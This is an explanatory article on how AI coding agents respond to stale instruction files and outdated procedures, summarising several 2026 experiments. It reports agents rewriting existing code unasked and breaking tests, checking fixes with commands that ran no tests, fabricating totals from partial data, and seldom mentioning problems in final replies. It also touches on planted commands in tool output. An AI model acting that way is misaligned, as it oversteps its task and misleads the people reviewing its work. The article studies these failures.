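# AI agents and outdated documentation: checking written steps against the observed state

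## Written procedures and how they become wrong

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files or clicks through screens, and reads the results. Agents often work from written procedures, such as a help page or the list of build commands that a programming team keeps beside its code. When people change the software without updating the procedure, its steps may no longer be correct. Researchers have studied outdated software documentation for decades, but how agents respond to it is a newer question, and most of the direct evidence dates from 2026.

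In March 2026, Amazon published a post about recent outages of its shopping website and app. It said one incident involved an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not describe the wiki page or the advice. It blamed the size of the outage on its own systems, which had let one user's error spread further than it should have, and said it had since updated its internal guidance.

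The post was a reply to a more damaging story in the Financial Times, which Roytburg (2026) summarizes in the Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The newspaper reported that Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that left shoppers unable to check out or see prices and account information. It also reported that an internal document prepared for a meeting on the outages at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but that this reference was removed before the meeting. According to an earlier Fortune article (2026), the Financial Times also reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies much of this. It says that no AI-written code contributed to any of the incidents, that its cloud business AWS was not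 involved, and that it introduced no new approval rules.

Amazon did not identify the outage that followed from the wiki advice, and Roytburg does not connect the wiki with the six-hour failure. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon attributed that failure to an erroneous code deployment. Business Insider, in a passage reposted under the headline *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, described an internal review of a different incident, on March 2, in which Amazon's AI tool Q was among the primary contributors. This may or may not be the wiki incident. Amazon is therefore the only source for the wiki's role, and the explanation suited Amazon because an old wiki page is less embarrassing than faulty AI-written code.

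Even so, the sequence is ordinary. Someone who opens an old wiki page can usually see signs of its age, such as the date of the last edit or a screenshot of a design the company no longer uses. Someone who gets advice that a tool drew from the same page doesn't see those signs unless the tool includes them. At Amazon, a person still had to act on the advice before it could affect the system, whereas an agent can carry it out itself.

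### Agents, harnesses and the texts they work from

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the program that loads the model's instructions, runs the actions the model specifies and returns the results. OpenAI uses the word in this sense for the software that runs the loop of Codex, its coding agent. The model generates a command, the harness runs it, and the model uses the output to generate the next command. The observed state is what the agent has read from the live system in this way, such as a screen, a file or a command's output. It can be no more accurate or complete than what the harness returns. For example, if the harness returns no new screenshot after a click, the agent cannot compare the result with the help page.

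Written procedures take several forms. Companies publish help pages for their users. Operations staff keep runbooks, which list the steps for recurring jobs and emergencies such as restoring a database from a backup. Programming teams write instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The programmer Sanglard explains that the harness loads the file when a session starts and injects it into the prompt. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness puts the file in a user message directly after the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions from the agent's maker (Xu and Wu, 2026, *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*). The model therefore reads the team's account of the project before it opens any of the code. Much of that account is procedure. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) labelled the contents of 332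 such files by hand and found testing instructions in 75.9% of them and steps for building and running the program in 63.0%.

Tool descriptions are shorter. Each states what one tool does and which parameters it takes, and the agent uses them to choose its tools. A skill file is a long how-to guide for a single technique, such as how a team migrates its database. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical length at 200 to 600 lines. Recorded paths are stored sequences of clicks or commands from an earlier successful run. Nobody wrote these as documentation, but an agent that replays one is still following a procedure, including anything specific to the screen on the day of the recording.

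### What a written step leaves out

Suppose a help page for administrators includes the step "Open Settings, choose Security, and click Reset two-factor authentication." Its preconditions, which must be true for the step to make sense, are that the reader has administrator rights and has the right employee's account open, and that the company manages its sign-ins in this product and not through an outside identity service. Its postcondition, which must be true afterwards if the step worked, is that the employee's page lists no registered device and the next sign-in starts with a request to register one. The help page leaves out both the preconditions and the postcondition because its author could count on a human reader to supply them.

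Real instruction files look much the same. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues reproduce a line that gives the command `pnpm run setup`, with a note that it installs dependencies, builds the project's command-line program, and is the required first step. This is better than most help pages because it includes the command's purpose and place in the order. It still does not include the software versions under which the command works or how a reader could tell that it had worked.

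Some indirect evidence suggests that such bare steps are the norm. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues sorted the AI configuration files in 441 company repositories by content, and the most common kind was the rules file, a list of imperatives. Their definition of a skill file includes trigger conditions and validation criteria, which come close to preconditions and postconditions, but only 38 of the repositories contained any skill files, packaged commands or definitions of specialised agents. An agent given only the action can tell whether it was able to perform a step, but it can't tell from the document whether it did so at the right time or whether the step achieved anything.

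### Four ways for a document to be wrong

Some instructions were never correct. An author may mistype an option or write a command from memory without running it, and the command then fails for every reader.

Others were correct when written but became wrong when the software changed. These are stale instructions. Treude and Baltes (2026) list several from public projects in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*. For example, the instruction file for dagu's user interface still contained the name of a function, `runDAGs`, that was no longer in the code, apparently because the developers had renamed it when they rewrote the interface. In the mistral.rs repository, AGENTS.md pointed to a conversion script that no longer existed.

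A document can also be correct, but for a different version or configuration from the one in use. Advice to replace `useContext()` with the newer `use()` is sound for a project on version 19 of React, a library for building web interfaces, but wrong for a project on version 18. The mistake is applying the advice to the wrong system, and an agent that edited the page to suit version 18 would make it wrong for its intended readers.

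Finally, a document can be incomplete even when every line in it is true. Suppose a runbook for a database migration gives the right commands in the right order but leaves out that the background workers must be stopped first. Each command runs, but the workers write records in the old format into the new tables. Files drafted by a model may be prone to this fault. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, had GPT-4o-mini generate instruction files using retrieved examples, and compared the results with what developers had written across 278 sections. Of these, 19.4% preserved the developers' intent in full, 19.4% were missing, and 61.2% kept the general purpose but dropped individual requirements or conditions. GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, so current models probably do better, but it is hard for any reviewer to notice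 that one condition is missing from text that reads well.

A line's wording often doesn't show whether it is stale or was wrong from the start. The `pnpm run setup` line quoted earlier corrected an earlier `pnpm setup`, and Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues do not report whether the older command ever worked. The difference matters in practice because the commit that removed the old function will often show what replaced it, while a line that never worked has no such commit.

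Two documents in the same project can also conflict. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections from instruction files in the same repositories and judged 16.1% of them divergent. Their example is Dawarich, an open-source application that stores a person's location history. In October 2026, agents following its AGENTS.md were to check JavaScript formatting with the tool Prettier, while its CLAUDE.md required a different tool, Biome, in a mode that rewrites the files. The maintainers may intend the difference, but an agent that loads only one of the files has no reason to suspect that the other differs.

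### Why outdated lines stay in place

When a programmer renames a function and misses one of the places that call it, the compiler or a test fails within minutes. Nothing flags a paragraph that still mentions the old name. Treude and Baltes say the basic reason documentation drifts from code is that compilers, tests and automated builds exercise the code continuously, while people update the text by hand, when they think of it. The person who changes the software may not know that the paragraph exists.

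Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that teams never modified 73.8% of the AI configuration files in their sample after first committing them. This widely quoted figure doesn't clearly show how often teams update instruction files, because it also counts settings files and agent definitions. The sample came from private repositories at 27 companies, and fewer than half of the 441 repositories contained any AI configuration files. The history covered about 14 months, from January 2025 to February 2026, so files added near the end had little time to need a change. An unmodified file also isn't outdated if what it describes hasn't changed.

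Studies of public repositories show more activity, but their results differ. Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, examined the history of 155 AGENTS.md files and found that 50% had never changed and 23% had changed once. Shanto and colleagues found a single recorded modification event for 40.4% of the files they analysed. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 files from projects already using coding agents and found that between 59% and 67% had changed in more than one commit, depending on the agent. They interpret this as evidence that the files are actively maintained configuration rather than forgotten documentation.

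That conclusion holds for the files as a whole but not for each line in them. In the same study, developers mostly added text. In a random sample of 100 later commits, 66 added instructions and 32 reworded existing ones, while labels for deletion appeared only 19 times. The median commit removed fewer than 15 words. A team can therefore edit its instruction file every week and still leave a false sentence in it for a year. Using a simple automatic check, Treude and Baltes found stale references in 23.0% of 356 public repositories. Among the more popular repositories that Shanto and colleagues examined, 42.2% of those with any instruction file had them in two or more formats, so one change in the software may require the same correction in several places.

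Well-staffed projects have the problem too. Supabase, which makes a database platform, kept a skill file on React for agents working on its code. A copy in a public catalogue of skills has this sentence in its section on React 19 patterns: "Supabase Studio currently uses React 18 — skip these patterns in Studio code." Studio is the company's dashboard. According to Xu and Wu, who traced the dates through the project's public pull requests, the sentence remained for 13 days after the developers moved Studio to React 19. They found a similar case in the repository of Codex itself, where for 24 days AGENTS.md contained an instruction to update a document that the developers had already deleted. The maintainers corrected both files.

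Thirteen days is quick for documentation, and an agent needs to read a skill file only for the tasks it covers. The harness loads an instruction file in every session, though, so agents read a false line every time until someone corrects it, and they mostly follow it even when the code contradicts it. The first half of the Supabase warning, the restriction to React 19 and later, is a precondition and stayed true throughout. Only the sentence about what the dashboard "currently" used became false. Without that sentence, an agent would have had to look up the installed version in the project's list of dependencies, and would have found the right answer both before and after the upgrade.

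### When the menu item is missing

Suppose an experienced administrator follows the imaginary help page and finds no item called Security in Settings. She investigates instead of giving up or clicking the closest match. She checks whether she has signed in with her administrator account, because products often hide items from ordinary users. She reads the other entries and opens "Identity and access" to look, since looking changes nothing. She may also check the date of the help page or the version number of the product. When she finds a button called "Remove registered devices", she considers whether it would do what the old button did. If she is unsure, she asks a colleague before she presses it. Afterwards, she checks that the employee can register a new phone.

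A person following an outdated procedure can work around a renamed control because she knows what the step was for. An agent needs the same knowledge, from its task or the document, to recognise the control under its new name. It also needs to see the current menu and to know the facts that distinguish the possible explanations for the mismatch: its own account's role, the product's version, and the date and version the page was written for. Help text pasted into a prompt has often lost the page's date and version. To confirm that the substitute control worked, the agent needs a postcondition to check. Its instructions must also let it depart from the text or stop and ask. If it is told to follow the runbook exactly and finds "Identity and access" where the page has "Security", it can only fail or disobey.

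## Rules and descriptions: why agents follow a file that the code contradicts

Xu and Wu point out that instruction files mix rules with descriptions. Their example of a rule is "Run the tests before you commit," which states what someone wants done. Nothing in the software can make it false, even if the team abandons the rule or breaks it every day. Their example of a description is "We use print for progress messages," which states how the code looks. Anyone can check it by opening a few modules, and it is false if they all use a logging library instead.

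The wording of an instruction often doesn't show whether it is a rule or a description. "Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command, but one team may have written it because they want plain output in the terminal and contributors kept adding a logging library. Another may have written it when every module happened to use print, to save newcomers the trouble of looking. If the code now uses logging, the first team would correct the code, while the second would correct the file.

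A single line can contain both a rule and a description. In the Supabase skill file, the statement that the dashboard used React 18 was a description, and the instruction to skip the newer patterns was a rule that depended on it. After the upgrade, the reason for the rule no longer applied, but the line was still worded as an instruction.

### How the file comes to outrank the code

Xu and Wu's explanation of why agents follow stale files starts from this mixture of rules and descriptions. Their first premise is that people who write these files phrase descriptions of the code as commands, and the descriptions still read as commands after they become false.

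The second premise is that the model receives the instruction file and the code in different ways. Claude Code introduces the file with a notice that its instructions take priority over the model's default behaviour and that the model "MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's agent, wraps the file in a tag that labels it as instructions, without such emphasis. Both harnesses also put a user-level file, which holds one person's standing instructions for all their projects, in the same message, before the project's file. The model receives existing code only as tool output, when the agent opens a source file.

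The third premise is that developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, an ordering researchers call the instruction hierarchy. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models of the time often gave the application developer's system message the same priority as text from users or third parties, so anyone who could plant a command in a web page or an email could redirect the model. They proposed ranking system messages first, user messages second and tool output last. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. To teach GPT-3.5 Turbo this order, they generated conversations containing such conflicts and trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked command. They trained it to ignore all instructions in web results. The trained model resisted attacks much better,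 but it also refused some harmless requests.

Companies have since included the idea in their specifications of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists tool messages under "No Authority", which means the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes using each instruction's authority level to settle conflicts. Researchers are also refining the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for instance, defines five levels.

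Together, the premises give a stale description the standing of an instruction, and the code that disproves it the standing of tool output. But this argument has a gap, because the hierarchy ranks commands, and code is not a command to the agent. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a web search returns a planted command along with the score of a basketball game, and the trained model ignores the command but still reports the score. A line of code that calls a logging library is, like the score, a fact that came from a tool, and the hierarchy gives the agent no reason to doubt it.

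The hierarchy implies that the code cannot cancel an instruction, but this matters only if the agent takes the line about print as an instruction. If it recognised the line as an outdated description, it could set the line aside without breaking the ranking, because OpenAI exempts instructions that the model suspects are mistaken. Much therefore depends on whether the agent sees that a sentence in the imperative may only describe the code.

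### Forty projects with an outdated file

To measure the behaviour, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects. Each had three to eight working modules, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Building the feature required four or five choices, each between two conventions, such as print or logging. The 16 kinds of choice included how to store amounts of money and how to read configuration. For each choice, the existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file called for the other. The conventions were reversed in some projects, so that a model's general preference for logging, for example, would not favour either the file or the code. The feature requests did not mention conventions.

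Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol worked without supervision. Each agent built each feature twice under each of two conditions, for a total of 320 runs. In one condition, the user-level file included a one-sentence instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when a repository's documentation and code disagreed, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply. In the other condition, the file did not include that sentence. A script classified the new code, and a separate model, which was not given the condition, judged whether each final reply named a conflict between the documentation and the code.

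Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) followed the stale file and 4.2% followed the existing code. Claude Code named the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file, so failure to notice the conflict can't explain its behaviour.

Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote existing modules to match the file. Xu and Wu counted a run as a rewrite if it removed at least 20 lines from existing Python files. These runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs when the researchers restored them. In one project, the agent replaced an enumeration, a fixed set of named values, with plain text constants because AGENTS.md called for them, so the original tests could no longer import the enumeration.

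With the sentence, 658 of 720 choices (91.4%) followed the code, and no agent rewrote existing modules.

| Result in Xu and Wu's experiment | Claude Code, without sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, without sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Final replies that named the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
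| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Claude Code passed every test in both conditions, even though most of its choices without the sentence went against the project's conventions. Only a reviewer, or someone who read the agent's final reply, would have known that the new module was full of print statements when the project used logging.

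### A wrong standard compared with no standard

Xu and Wu credit an earlier experiment with first showing that agents follow a written rule over code that contradicts it. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) put ten engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md and had agents write a series of request handlers in a workspace whose existing modules broke some or all of the rules. The agents received the tasks one at a time and had to make the same decisions again for each handler. Across 39 trials in two harnesses, the agents followed STYLE.md on every decision where it conflicted with the existing code.

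The agents followed the standard even when it prescribed a worse practice than the existing code used. The researchers set up some trials this way to check whether the agents were simply writing sensible code that happened to match the standard. In these trials, the agents used floating-point numbers for money, which can introduce rounding errors, although the existing code counted in whole cents.

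In a further comparison, Mohammadi and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong standard. They ran ten trials of twelve tasks under each of three conditions and scored 3,385 decisions by whether the agent had written the better form. The agent did so in every decision when the standard agreed with the code, in 33% when there was no standard and it had only the code to go by, and in none when the standard prescribed the worse form.

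They conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place. This holds for a file like theirs, in which every contested line is wrong, but a real instruction file also contains build commands and rules that still hold, so it makes more sense to delete only the wrong line. Correcting the line is considerably better than deleting it, because even when nothing contradicted the code, agents chose the better form in at most 33% of decisions, and some of those choices may have come from the models' own habits.

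### How well the explanation holds up

Both experiments leave little doubt that agents follow the document, but they are less informative about why. Xu and Wu's two conditions differed only in a statement about which source takes precedence, and the stale file arrived through the same channel in both. Their result shows that agents obey an explicit statement of precedence, but any explanation in which agents generally follow instructions would predict that.

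A simpler explanation is that the agent reads the file as what the team currently wants and the code as not yet updated to match. In one reply that fits this explanation, Claude Code reported that four existing modules "still use logging" and other conventions that "go against CLAUDE.md". A new employee with no training in instruction hierarchies might read them the same way. The wording of a final reply is weak evidence of how a model reached its decision, but this explanation is at least as natural as one based on the channel.

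A direct test would move the same stale line from, for example, AGENTS.md to a README that the agent opens for itself. Mohammadi and colleagues' setup comes close to this by accident. Neither Claude Code nor Codex CLI is set up to load STYLE.md automatically, so the agents presumably opened it with the same tool they used for the code. If so, the agents followed the standard even though it and the code both arrived as tool output, which is evidence that the channel isn't the whole explanation.

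This evidence isn't decisive, however. Mohammadi and colleagues report in an appendix that they had to rebuild the condition without a standard because its tasks still told the agent to reread the missing file. The tasks in the other conditions therefore seem to have included that instruction. A user's instruction to consult STYLE.md could give the file authority, which is the exception OpenAI allows for tool output. Mohammadi and colleagues do not determine whether the agents responded to the document's authority, to its being prose rather than code, or to the order in which they read the document and the code.

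In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) swapped the locations of the rules in four conflicting pairs and tested nine older model builds over a total of 916 runs. Overall, agents gave equal priority to rules in system prompts, project files and user messages, lower priority to rules in tool descriptions, and the lowest to rules in skill descriptions. A rule's location therefore affects whether an agent follows it. Xu and Wu cite this as an example of the ordering in practice, but the experiment tested tool descriptions, which explain how to use a tool, and not what tools return. It also tested conflicts only between rules, not between rules and existing code. Only six of the nine builds showed the full order when analysed separately.

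Xu and Wu's results also contain an exception. Claude Code followed the file less than half the time for choices about money and configuration, although these lines arrived in the same message as all the others, so a line's content evidently matters as well as its channel. The model's habits may be part of the reason. In the main test by Huang and colleagues, all 12 models complied less often with rules that went against what models do unprompted, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points compared with their overall scores. Xu and Wu tested each convention in both directions, so a model that always stored money the same way, whatever the file specified, would have matched the file about half the time.

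The added sentence contained both a statement that the code takes precedence and a request to report inconsistencies. Claude Code was already reporting them, so for that agent the statement of precedence probably made the difference. Codex CLI went from naming the conflict in 2 replies to naming it in all 80, and the request may have led it to compare the file with the code. Xu and Wu tested only one wording, so their data can't separate the two effects. They also didn't run the projects without an instruction file. If their agents had behaved like those of Mohammadi and colleagues, deleting the file would have produced far less agreement with the code than adding the sentence did, because the sentence also prompts the agent to check the code.

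The explanation is plausible and probably partly true, but no one has tested its central claim about the channel. The sentence worked in these projects whether or not the explanation is right.

### When the code is the part that lags

The sentence works only if the file is the outdated source, as it was in every project Xu and Wu built. Suppose a team has 40 modules that all use print and decides to move to logging. On Monday they write "Use logging for progress messages" in AGENTS.md, and by Friday they have converted three modules. A developer whose user-level file contains the sentence then asks an agent for a new feature. The agent finds that AGENTS.md calls for logging but 37 of the 40 modules use print, so it follows the existing code and uses print. The team now has one more module to convert, and if agents add old-style modules as fast as people convert them, the migration never ends.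 Without the sentence, the agent would probably have used logging, as the team wanted.

It may be impossible to tell this case from a stale file by looking at the repository. Xu and Wu used each convention in both directions, so some of their projects have a file that calls for logging and code that uses print throughout. A team on the first day of the migration to logging would have exactly the same files. Xu and Wu could treat the file as stale because they had decided that it was. Their measure records whether the agent followed the code, not whether it did what a team would have wanted.

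Some of the trials by Mohammadi and colleagues resembled a migration, with a standard that described good practice and older code that did the opposite. The agents followed the standard and wrote the better code. Nobody has run those trials with Xu and Wu's sentence added, but agents that followed it literally would copy the worse code, including its use of floating-point numbers for money.

The same problem can affect genuine rules. Suppose an instruction file has the line "Never write customers' email addresses to the log" and an old module does so. A rule can't be false, but the documentation and the code still disagree, and an agent that literally applied the sentence about following the code would repeat the violation. That sentence refers to "conventions", which may be enough to keep a careful model from this mistake, but none of the 16 kinds of choice in the experiment tested it.

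"The existing code" is ambiguous in a partly converted repository. Xu and Wu's projects used one convention throughout, but a real project may use logging in its newest modules and print in the rest. An agent that follows the majority of modules will use the old convention until the migration is more than half complete.

Edit history can often show whether the file is stale or the team is still changing the code to match it. Most teams keep their code in Git, a version-control system that records every change and can show when each line was last edited. If someone wrote the line about print in March and the modules switched to logging in June, the file is stale. If the line about logging is a week old and the modules that use print are two years old, the team is probably migrating to logging. A commit message such as "Replace print with logging" would be stronger evidence because it gives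 the direction of the change.

An agent has to check when the line was last changed, because the date of the file can mislead. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) traced three stale lines in active public repositories, all naming paths that the repository contradicted. The lines had stayed in place through 2, 4 and 13 later edits to their files. An agent that checked only when each file was last changed would have taken all three files to be recently maintained.

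Even line dates can be misleading or unavailable. A commit that only reformats a file gives old lines a new date, and so does copying them into a new file. Some harnesses don't give the agent access to the project's history. An agent can also mislead the next one by following a stale line. If it adds a module that uses print, the newest code in the repository matches that line, and the next agent to compare dates may conclude that the team is moving towards print.

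Xu and Wu suggest that the makers of agent software put the same rule in their system prompts, so that users don't have to add it. Developers who add the rule themselves can remove it when a migration begins, but a vendor can't know which of its customers are in the middle of one. Asking the agent to report inconsistencies is safer as a universal default, because it leaves the decision to someone who can find out which source is out of date, provided that person reads the agent's reply.

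A team in the middle of a migration can remove most of the doubt by writing down both the old state and the new one: "We are moving from print to logging. Use logging in new modules, and leave the old ones alone until we convert them." This note contains a description and a rule that are easy to tell apart. An agent that finds print in an old module has no conflict to resolve, because it has read that the migration is unfinished. The last clause also gives an agent like Codex CLI a reason not to rewrite the old modules unprompted. The description will become outdated when the team converts the last module, and someone will have to remember to delete it.

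## Failures that look like success

An agent that follows an outdated coding convention still produces code that runs, but it can't follow an instruction as written if that instruction names a moved folder or a deleted command. What happens next depends largely on whether the agent can see that the step failed.

A silent failure is a step that appears to succeed but has the wrong effect or none. For example, a recorded click may land on a different button after an update and open the wrong screen, or a database query may return half the rows with no sign that the rest are missing. In a clean failure, the system refuses the step or the step stops with an error the agent can see, such as the shell printing "command not found" when a runbook gives a command that no longer exists.

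### Why agents miss silent failures

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a failed tool call reaches the model only as text in the conversation. The harness can also mark the result as an error. If neither the text nor the mark shows a problem, the conversation looks the same as after a success, and the agent goes on to the next step.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials of multi-step tasks such as booking travel and managing files. Each trial had either a single inserted fault or, for comparison, none. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials without a fault, so some of the detections in the other trials probably had nothing to do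 with the fault. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and newer ones may do better.

An agent that misses a fault may state a wrong answer as fact. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied 2,100 runs in which they had arranged for a tool to fail. When the system denied permission to read a file, 78.1% of runs ended with the agent reporting that it couldn't get the data or giving no answer, and 15.3% ended with a wrong or unsupported answer. When the tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% ended with a wrong or unsupported answer. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had added up only the half of the rows that it received. Agents that received partial or garbled data mostly accepted it immediately, and in 91% of those runs they repeated the faulty call at most once.

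A visible error gives the agent a reason to recover, but the agent still has to choose the right response. Woo and colleagues gave six open models temporary errors that called for a simple retry, and five of the six retried in at most 37% of cases. They classify a missing file as an ambiguous error because the agent may need to try another path, run another command or report to the user. An outdated path in a document produces this kind of error.

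### A test command that runs no tests

One of the three stale lines that Mehtiyev and colleagues traced comes from pyflow, an open-source program for analysing Python code. Its AGENTS.md gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for running one group of tests. On July 14, 2026, the developers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds` but did not update the command. The researchers then introduced a small bug that made one test fail and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix it.

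In a typical run, the agent's first three calls were a search, a read and an edit that fixed the bug. In its fourth call, the agent ran the documented command to check the fix and piped the output through `tail`. The folder named in the command no longer existed, so pytest found no tests and exited with an error, but the shell reported success because `tail` had succeeded. The agent needed two more calls to run the right tests. When the researchers corrected the documented command, the agent checked its fix in one call, for a total of four calls instead of six.

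The shell reported success based on the program's exit status, a number that a program returns when it ends. GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status*, in the Bash manual, explains that zero means success and any other number means failure, so that different numbers can indicate different kinds of failure. Another program can check this number without interpreting the printed text. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, pytest returns 0 only if it found tests and all of them passed. It returns 1 if some tests failed, 4 if the command was wrong and 5 if it found no tests.

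The pipe, the vertical bar that sends one program's output to another, hid the failure. The `tail` program prints only the last lines of its input, and agents presumably use it to shorten long test reports. GNU's *3.2.3 Pipelines* explains that, by default, Bash returns only the exit status of the last command in the chain. Here `tail` had successfully printed the last lines of an error message, so the status was zero, and Claude Code did not mark the call as an error.

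People make the same mistake without agents. Atlassian's *Pipelines builds succeeds even on command failure* describes it in Bitbucket Pipelines, a service that builds and tests code automatically. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a study of agent harnesses, describes a related fault in a release test that stored a program's exit status but never checked it. The test failed only on unexpected output, so a program that crashed without printing anything passed.

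The pyflow failure was only partly silent, because Sonnet could still read the printed message that the folder was missing and no tests had run. Claude Haiku 5.5, the other model in the study, discarded the error message as well in 16 of the 38 runs in which it used the old path.

### Three stale lines in 732 runs

The other two lines are in cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, and aghub, a project written in Rust. Cog's instruction file gives the old location of code that has since moved to another file. In aghub's CLAUDE.md, the steps for adding an agent to the program use a folder that the developers have since moved to a separate package. A second instruction file in aghub already gave the new location.

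Mehtiyev and colleagues wrote 22 tasks, each a bug that the project's own tests could detect. Agents attempted every task under three conditions, which differed only in whether the line in the instruction file was stale, corrected or removed. Haiku and Sonnet each repeated every task five to seven times in Claude Code, for 732 runs in total. The prompt contained only a bug report, so the agents learned of the old path from the instruction file, which the harness loaded.

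| Result in the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues | Stale line | Corrected line | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that used the old path: test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Runs that used the old path: procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Runs that used the old path: code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Sonnet's tool calls per run, test command | 7.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
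| Haiku's tool calls per run, test command | 16.0 | 18.2 | 14.0 |
| Bugs fixed, all three cases | 242 of 244 | 240 of 244 | 242 of 244 |

The large differences between the three lines come mainly from the tasks. Every pyflow task ended with running the tests, so almost every agent needed the test command. No cog task required the file that the stale line named. The bug report or the first test run pointed to the faulty file within two calls, so the agents had no reason to look elsewhere. The result of 0 in 84 therefore isn't evidence that agents distrust outdated code locations.

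The aghub tasks show the effect of the task most clearly because the bug reports came in two forms. Broad reports, such as "some agent descriptor behavior is wrong", gave the agent nowhere to start except the folder in the instruction file, and agents used that old folder in 39 of 40 runs. Other reports named the faulty function. With these, Haiku searched for the function by name and used the old folder in only 4 of 20 runs, while Sonnet still used it in 12 of 20. The reports given to Sonnet also named the function's current module, so better information in the task did not always stop it from following the file.

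### What the stale lines cost

Sonnet used 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale test command and 5.8 with the corrected one, and it used more with the stale command in seven of the eight tasks. Mehtiyev and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Sonnet also used more tokens with the stale command, 195,000 per run compared with 152,000, but this difference wasn't significant even before correction. Haiku used fewer calls with the stale command, but its runs varied so much that the data are compatible with anything from 18 fewer calls per task to 9 more.

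For the aghub procedure, the stale line added about two calls for both models when the report was broad and almost none when it named the function. The extra work was small, and the agents fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions.

The stale test command had a more worrying effect on checking. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with it, the first check of the fix ran no tests. This never happened with the corrected command. Across both models, 64 of the 80 stale runs included at least one such empty test call, and Claude Code marked none of those calls as errors. The missing aghub folder was easier to notice, because Claude Code marked the failed call as an error in 33 of the 55 runs that used it.

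### Recovery without repair

Agents used an old path in 133 runs and later reached the right one in 130 of them, usually in about two calls. In 98 runs, they found it by searching the repository. The harness had often labelled the failures as successes, but the error text was still in the output, which probably explains much of the high recovery rate.

The agent's final reply mentioned the mismatch in only 21 of the 133 runs. Of those, 17 came from the 20 Sonnet runs on pyflow in which the report named the function. In those 20 runs, Sonnet usually discovered that the folder was missing while checking its fix. In its other 20 pyflow runs, it discovered this earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it in its final reply. An agent may be more likely to report a problem that affects its claim to have fixed the bug than one it has already worked around.

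No final reply proposed correcting the stale line, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The task was to fix a bug, and many maintainers would not want an agent to change unrelated files without asking. Haiku sometimes gave this reason when it pointed out other outdated parts of aghub's CLAUDE.md and left them alone. Failing to report the stale line is a bigger fault than failing to edit it, because maintainers can't correct a line they don't know is stale.

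Mehtiyev and colleagues describe the stale line as documentation debt. The term comes from technical debt, which programmers use for a shortcut that keeps creating extra work until someone fixes it. The principal is the work needed for the fix, here an edit to one line. The interest is the extra work each agent does when it reaches the line. If agents fixed 20 bugs a day in that part of pyflow and used two extra calls per bug, as Sonnet did, the team would pay for 40 unnecessary calls a day. The researchers measured the extra work from one encounter but not how often agents meet stale lines in ordinary work, so the total is unknown.

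### Correcting the line or deleting it

Deleting the stale line prevented most uses of the old path, but only correcting it prevented all of them. With the aghub line removed, agents still went to the old folder in 20 runs, all of which had a broad report. No file mentioned that folder any more, and the agents guessed it from the structure of the code.

Deleting the stale line also removes its useful information. Even with the wrong folder, a reader could still learn from the pyflow line that this group of tests existed and that pytest ran them. Without it, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests and used 7.8 calls per run, the same as with the stale line.

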